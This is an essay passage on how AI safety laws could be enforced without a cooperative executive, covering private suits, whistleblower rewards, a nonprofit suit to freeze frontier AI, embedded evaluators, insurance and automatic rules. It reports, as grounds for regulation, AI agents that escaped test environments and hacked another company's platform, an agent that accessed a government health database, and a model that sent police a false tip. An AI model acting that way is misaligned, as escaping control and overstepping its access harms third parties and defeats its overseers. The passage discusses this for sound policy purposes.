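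The Supreme Court held in 1987 that the Clean Water Act does not allow citizen suits over violations that are entirely in the past. A developer that reported an escaped model four months late would no longer be breaking the law by the time anyone found out. Congress allowed suits over repeated past violations in the Clean Air Act, and an AI law would need a similar clause.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

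The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf. If a developer sells a model to the health department after falsely certifying that it ran safety tests, an engineer who knows this can file a sealed complaint. If the case succeeds, the developer owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the engineer usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the recovery.

The executive can stop these cases more easily than any other kind of private suit. The Justice Department can take over a case and then ask the judge to dismiss it, even if the whistleblower objects. In 2023 the Supreme Court held 8–1 that judges should almost always grant these requests. An agency can also weaken a case by continuing to pay the developer after learning of the fraud, which courts treat as strong evidence that the false statement did not matter.

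In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled these suits unconstitutional because the whistleblower exercises executive power without being appointed to office. The whistleblower and the government both appealed. *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthens the judge's argument because it treats suing on the government's behalf as executive power.

States can reward people who sue to enforce state law, and the president does not control those rewards. Under California's Private Attorneys General Act, workers can sue employers for penalties that the state could have claimed, and they keep 35 percent. If SB 53, California's AI safety law, had a similar provision, an engineer could sue when the state attorney general did not.

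### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want two injunctions. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing. The other would bar them from using AI that autonomously carries out or directs research on more capable systems.

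Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. The complaint also cites other incidents, such as an OpenAI agent accessing an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, including Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

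The legal claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
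- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No judge had ruled by mid-November, and the companies' formal answers were not due before mid-December.

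#### Standing

The groups say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This argument for standing would probably fail in federal court. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the abortion drug mifepristone by medical groups that opposed abortion, and held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by spending money to oppose something. But in 2023 California's supreme court ruled that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna under the state's Unfair Competition Law because the association's staff had spent time responding to Aetna's policy, though spending on the lawsuit itself does not count.

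This may be one reason the groups chose a state court. The companies could try to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge who found that the groups had no standing there would have to send it back.

#### Proving harm that has not happened

The groups' best evidence is the incidents they list, because these have already happened and could happen again. But the incidents support a narrower order than the groups want. A judge worried about escaping agents could require the companies to test them without internet access instead of freezing development.

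The executives' warnings are more dramatic but are weaker evidence. Amodei's 25 percent is an estimate about the whole future of AI, whereas the judge has to decide what will happen if five companies release their next models. A court would also generally treat his words as evidence against Anthropic, not Google. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of control problems substantial but the case for this particular injunction much harder to make. He notes that nobody can perfectly predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and that regulators allow them because people can test and monitor the risks. The nonprofits could reply that aircraft and medicines need approval before they are sold, while frontier models do not.

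#### A judge as regulator

Under California law, judges may decline an unfair competition case that would make them do a regulator's work. They also cannot forbid conduct that the legislature has chosen to permit. AI developers can argue that the legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose to require disclosure rather than impose a ban when it passed SB 53.

The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in 2011, when it rejected a federal nuisance suit by several states against power companies over greenhouse gases. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that judges lack an agency's scientific, economic and technological resources. The Court also held that Congress had ended such federal claims by authorizing the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate those emissions, even if the agency never did so. A federal AI law could remove private claims in the same way and leave the public relying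 on an agency that does nothing, so Congress should state which existing claims survive.

A freeze would be particularly hard to supervise. The judge would have to decide whether a new model that was better at chemistry but worse at coding was "more capable", and how much research an AI system could do before it was directing the work. The order would bind only the five companies, so competitors in China and elsewhere could continue. It would at least take effect quickly, because in California an injunction that forbids something normally stays in force during an appeal, while one that requires a company to act is usually on hold until the appeal ends.

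Earlier lawsuits seeking to pause AI failed. A proposed class action in 2023 asked a federal court to temporarily halt commercial access to OpenAI's products and further work on them (Xie and Poritz, 2023). The plaintiffs soon dropped it, and in 2024 a federal judge dismissed a similar suit, objecting that much of it consisted of policy grievances.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has better prospects because he does not have to show a private injury and is asking for less. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Uthmeier is a Republican, which suggests that enforcement against AI companies need not come only from Democratic states.

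The nonprofits' suit could be useful even if they lose. If it survives early motions to dismiss, they can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which an unwilling regulator would never do. They could also ask for a narrower order. SB 53 lets only the attorney general collect its penalties, but California courts have often let private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to stop violations of statutes they could not enforce directly. A group that lost money because a developer broke its own safety framework might get an order requiring the developer to follow it, which would be much easier for a judge to write and check.

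### Objections to private enforcement

The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank in Washington, opposes lawsuits brought for profit. A lawyer paid a share of the winnings has reason to choose the case that pays best, which may not involve the most dangerous violation. Companies may also settle weak cases because a trial costs more. Illinois's fingerprint law shows how large the potential damages can be. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for having employees log in with their fingerprints.

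The Illinois legislature changed the law the next year so that each person could recover damages only once. An AI statute could start with a cap, or offer injunctions and legal fees without damages, as the Clean Water Act does. Either would remove most of the profit from suing, but fewer lawyers would then be willing to take on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and nonprofit groups would bring most of the cases.

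Texas's SB 8 is the usual example of private enforcement gone wrong. The 2021 law banned abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, when the Constitution still protected it. It barred state officials from enforcing the ban and let anyone sue a person who performed or assisted an abortion, for at least $10,000. Clinics could not find an official to sue, so they could not get the law blocked in advance, and most immediately stopped providing abortions after six weeks. Abortions in Texas fell by about half within a month, although hardly anyone had sued.

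Critics of private enforcement can fairly object that an AI law might use the same technique to scare companies away from lawful work. But much of SB 8's harm came from features that an AI law could leave out. SB 8 let people sue without any connection to the abortion, barred defendants who won from recovering legal fees, and was designed to keep courts from reviewing it. An AI law could require plaintiffs to show an injury or a real public interest, let defendants recover legal fees for frivolous suits, and let developers challenge the law before anyone sues under it.

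Private plaintiffs can also attack safety measures. The chatbot users who filed the antitrust suit in September, from Florida and California according to Law360, object to the companies' plan to slow down together. Antitrust law already allows such cases, and a right to sue over AI safety would not stop them.

The most important safety objection to private lawsuits is that they could make developers less candid. If every incident report could become evidence in a damages suit, a developer's lawyers would advise engineers to write down as little as possible, and regulators would learn less about near misses. Air safety law partly solves this problem by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of damages cases while leaving the underlying facts available. Congress could likewise bar plaintiffs from using an incident report against a developer that filed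 it promptly, but give them access to the logs. A developer that never reported would not get this protection.

A notice period like the Clean Water Act's would also limit the number of suits. If a regulator has 60 days to act on a breach before anyone else can sue, private lawyers will have few cases to bring while the regulator is working properly. The rule would have to specify that only a government suit seeking a substantial penalty or a halt blocks private suits, or developers will do what Laidlaw did and ask a friendly regulator to sue them.

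## Audits, insurance and rules that take effect automatically

A lawsuit needs a plaintiff, and a regulator's order needs an official willing to sign it. Congress can make a law less dependent on either by specifying what happens when nobody acts. For AI, the most important such default is whether a developer may release a model unless the regulator objects, or must wait for approval.

### Objection or approval

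Some federal laws let a company proceed unless an agency objects, and others make it wait for approval. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 tested both. A company may sell shares to the public 20 days after it files a registration statement, unless the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) intervenes. Companies usually waive this right and wait for clearance, but with most SEC staff on leave, the software company Navan let the 20 days run out and went public. Drug companies couldn't do the same, because nobody may sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and during the shutdown the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee.

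Which rule is safer for AI depends on what is wrong with the regulator.

| The regulator | Release unless it objects | No release until it approves |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Every model goes out, including unsafe ones | No model goes out, including safe ones |
| Favours a company | Stays silent about its models | Approves its models after a cursory look |
| Punishes a company | Has to issue an objection, which the company can challenge | Can leave the application unanswered |

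Under an approval rule like the MONITOR Act's, an administration that disliked the law would probably approve everything, because developers kept waiting would sue. Those approvals would still be easier to challenge than a failure to object, because an approval is a signed decision. But if such a rule had been in force during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the administration could have delayed a decision on the next version of Claude, and Anthropic would have had to prove that the delay was unreasonable.

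Congress has let courts review some cases in which an agency fails to act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has 60 days to object to a change in electricity rates. In October 2021 its four commissioners split evenly over a new trading platform for southeastern utilities, so the plan took effect. Under a 2018 amendment, such a deadlock counts as an order accepting the change. Opponents could therefore appeal, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit made FERC reconsider. An AI statute could likewise treat the Commerce Secretary's failure to answer a verifier's warning within ten days as a decision not to suspend the model. A plaintiff would still need standing, but the court could require the Secretary to give reasons.

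Congress could also let developers release a model once an auditor had certified the required tests, unless the regulator published a reasoned objection within 30 days. If the regulator did nothing, developers could still release models, but only tested ones, though much would depend on the auditor.

Any of these rules would miss some of the worst dangers if it applied only to public release, so it would have to apply from the start of internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that severe loss-of-control risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

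### Deadlines with consequences

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a reporting channel, but missing the deadline has no consequence. Congress wrote stronger deadlines for hazardous waste in 1984 because it distrusted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under Reagan. It banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste after a series of fixed dates, unless the EPA had set treatment standards by then. Lawyers call such a clause a hammer. The last date was May 8, 1990, and the EPA issued its final large set of standards that day. Hammers work partly because delay hurts the industry, which then presses the agency to finish.

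A hammer clause for AI could bar developers from using new models above the computing threshold if Commerce had not licensed a verifier within a year. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asks for a gentler version that would leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. A president who wanted to get rid of California's rules would then have to build the federal system first.

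But even an automatic ban works only if companies are afraid to break it, and Apple and Google stopped being afraid of the TikTok ban once they had the attorney general's letters. Such letters would protect companies much less if states or private plaintiffs could sue over the same breach, since the attorney general can't give up other parties' claims.

Automatic rules also need a measurable trigger. Since 1991, a bank whose capital falls too low has automatically lost the right to pay dividends, and regulators normally have 90 days to take over one whose equity falls to 2 percent of its assets. Congress wrote these rules after regulators had let insolvent savings banks stay open through much of the 1980s.

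AI has no measure as reliable as a capital ratio. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recently estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. If a law required a pause once the pace of improvement doubled, the choice of method could decide whether the law applied.

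A duty to publish is less exposed to this problem, because anyone can see whether a company has posted a required audit on its website, even if few people can judge how good the audit is.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but two developers have already given outsiders access voluntarily. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

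On November 5, METR published findings from an 11-week assessment of Anthropic. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider without access to internal data could hardly have made that criticism credibly.

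On November 27 the chair of a UK House of Commons committee wrote to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later to supply the unredacted report, because the missing information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Her concern is serious, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could make AI less safe. But a committee could read the evidence in private, and a statute could require the company to provide it.

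OpenAI has a narrower arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

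*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also finds it much more restrictive than he promised.

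These assessors depend on the company, though not on the president. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has there. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture also sells its clients services built on Claude, so its independence is open to question.

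Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, and their regulator can issue orders. Even this may not be enough, since Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023.

Congress could make the assessors harder to remove by requiring developers to admit them on minimum terms. It could also require a developer that withdrew access to announce this within a day, and allow the assessors to send an unredacted report to a congressional committee or a state attorney general. Neither step would involve the Commerce Department.

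### Insurers and customers

An audit matters only if someone acts on a bad result, and investors and stock exchanges can do so as well as officials. In October 2024, the accounting firm Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro because it no longer trusted what the managers told it. The shares fell by about a third that day. The Nasdaq stock exchange gave the company until February 25, 2025 to file its overdue accounts or face delisting, and Super Micro filed them on the last day.

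A law could give insurers a similar role by making liability insurance a condition of operating, as the United States already does for trucking companies. An insurer that cancels a trucking company's policy must give the federal regulator 30 days' notice, and the company loses its authority to operate unless it finds new cover. Insurers also have their own reasons to care about safety. If a developer had a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in insured losses, its policy would cost at least $100 million a year. Better controls that halved the risk would save about $50 million a year, but the insurer would want an auditor's evidence before lowering the price. A president has fairly little leverage over insurers because states supervise most of them.

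But insurance only covers losses that someone can claim. If a model escaped and hurt nobody, the insurer would owe nothing. Insurers may also refuse to sell. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Frontier developers could pool their risk, as nuclear operators do. Each large reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance, and after a worse accident all the operators would have to pay into a shared fund of about $16 billion. But if the law required AI developers to have more cover than anyone would sell, it would amount to a ban. Congress would then probably ask the Treasury to act as insurer, which would make the law depend on the executive again.

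Customers could also help enforce the rules. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national registry of frontier models, to which developers would confidentially report each model's size, training data, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as American employers do if they fail to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Suspending a model's registration would therefore act as an off-switch, and software might check the registration each time a customer used the model.

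Hadfield's registry depends on the government to suspend a dangerous model, but Congress could also make registrations expire automatically every six months unless the developer filed a current audit and proof of insurance. If a registration lapsed, hospitals and banks would have a legal reason to stop using the model, and their lawyers would probably insist on it. But a president who abused the registry could cut off all of a developer's business customers at once, which would make it a much stronger weapon than the Pentagon's supply chain label. The official in charge should therefore have no more discretion than a county clerk who records a deed.

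### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield has also proposed, with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that private companies do much of the regulating. The government would set the required outcomes, for example that a model must not help a terrorist group build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Licensed companies would compete to turn each outcome into tests and rules, and every developer would have to hire one of them.

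Hadfield's main precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, subject to SEC approval, and can fine or expel them. FINRA has no competitor, whereas Hadfield wants several regulators, partly so that the government can credibly threaten to close one. Competition should also attract investment in better tests. A regulator that competes for clients has a reason to be lenient, but in her scheme it would lose its whole market if the government found that it was not achieving the required outcomes.

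That safeguard fails if the government stops checking, and Hadfield accepts that the integrity of the model "rests entirely" on the government's capacity to regulate the private regulators. An unwilling administration could license the most lenient applicants and never revoke a license. Credit rating agencies are a warning, because the companies whose products they rate choose and pay them. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 percent of them.

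Changing who chooses the auditor can help a good deal. In 2013 Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a dirty factory as clean than auditors the factories hired themselves, and the factories cut their pollution. Congress could have a lottery assign auditors to AI developers, which would leave an unfriendly official little to decide.

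The law limits how far private regulators can replace the government. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that could halt a model would therefore need a government agency overseeing it, but one that only inspects models and publishes its findings would not.

### Poland's fines

A court's penalty can be collected from a government that refuses to pay, as the EU did by deducting fines from Poland's funding. In July 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend a new chamber of its supreme court that could punish judges, and it later fined Poland €1 million a day for not complying. The court halved the daily fine in April 2023, after Poland had made some changes, and the fines stopped that June. They came to roughly €550 million.

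The Commission could collect the fines without Polish bailiffs or a Polish signature because it already held the money. The effect of the fines is less clear. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022 but replaced it with a similar one. The EU was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money, which probably mattered more than the fines.

American mining companies have to post a bond before they dig, and they lose it if they don't restore the land. A state could easily do something similar with AI by requiring a frontier developer to post $1 billion with a bank, which would pay out when a court found a serious breach.

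Withholding money from the US government is much harder, because no outside body holds its funds. In 2025 legislators in several states proposed holding back payments to Washington if it withheld federal funds in defiance of a court, but states owe Washington far less than it owes them, and federal law would probably override these plans. Congress can come closer by restricting officials' budgets. Its defence law of December 2025 withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. An AI statute could cut the Commerce Secretary's office budget for every month in which a court found the department in violation of an order. But the executive would still control the payments, and the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute an official who spent the money anyway.

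### One strong channel or several weak ones

Each of these devices is an enforcement channel, a way for a breach to lead to a penalty or a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress can choose between one channel that works 70 percent of the time and three that each work 40 percent of the time. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so at least one works about 78 percent of the time.

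Real channels often share a cause of failure. Suppose the three are a suit by California's attorney general, a private suit under state law and a state insurance requirement. Congress could end them all by overriding state AI laws. Let *q* be the chance that it does. If each channel still works 40 percent of the time overall, it must work with probability 0.4 / (1 − *q*) when Congress leaves state law alone. The chance that at least one works is then

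(1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − 0.4 / (1 − *q*))³]

| Chance that Congress overrides state law | Chance that at least one channel works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 60% | 40% |

A 20 percent risk of preemption removes the three channels' whole advantage over the single channel. At 60 percent, the three are no better than one of them alone, because they always succeed or fail together. Replacing one of them with a channel that Congress can't close helps. If the European Commission took the place of the private suit, with the same 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one channel succeeds at a 30 percent risk of preemption would rise from 64 to 74 percent. The channels should also not all rely on the same evidence, because if one whistleblower is the only source for all of them, they all fail when she stays silent.

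The single channel's 70 percent success rate may also be misleading. Suppose the channel is the Commerce Department, which succeeds 95 percent of the time under a president who wants the law to work and 20 percent of the time under one who does not. If two in three presidents want it to work, the average is 70 percent. But the law would fail 80 percent of the time under an unwilling president, the kind it most needs to withstand.

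### When the automatic rule is wrong

Extra channels also make mistakes more likely. If each of three independent channels had a 10 percent chance of wrongly halting a safe model, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one did. An elected president may also have good reasons to relax a safety rule, such as a required test that turns out to be useless. A law that a lawless president can't stop is harder for a lawful one to correct, and the voters who elected him may reasonably object. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about accountability in *Slaughter*.

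The federal budget has already had this problem. In 2011 Congress wrote automatic spending cuts meant to be so unpleasant that it would agree on something better. It failed to agree, and the cuts began in March 2013. When they forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave that April and flights ran late, Congress fixed that part within a week, but it left cuts of about $1.5 billion to medical research in place for the rest of the budget year. So Congress may quickly correct an automatic AI rule that takes a popular chatbot offline, but a pointless test that delays a tool for chemists could survive for years.

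The law can let the president correct it publicly by suspending a rule for all developers at once, with published reasons that a court could review. The suspension would end after 90 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it. He could not exempt a single company or forgive past violations. Trump ignored a similar option in the TikTok law, a one-time 90-day extension, so this one would probably work only if someone besides the US attorney general could enforce the rule.

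An expiry date for the whole law would be a simpler but riskier correction. A widely supported federal law that protected companies sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed on September 30, 2025, because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. A president who disliked an AI safety law could wait for it to expire and veto the renewal. It would be safer to put expiry dates only on the technical details, such as the computing threshold and the list of tests, and to let the auditors' own published standards apply if Congress failed to update those details.
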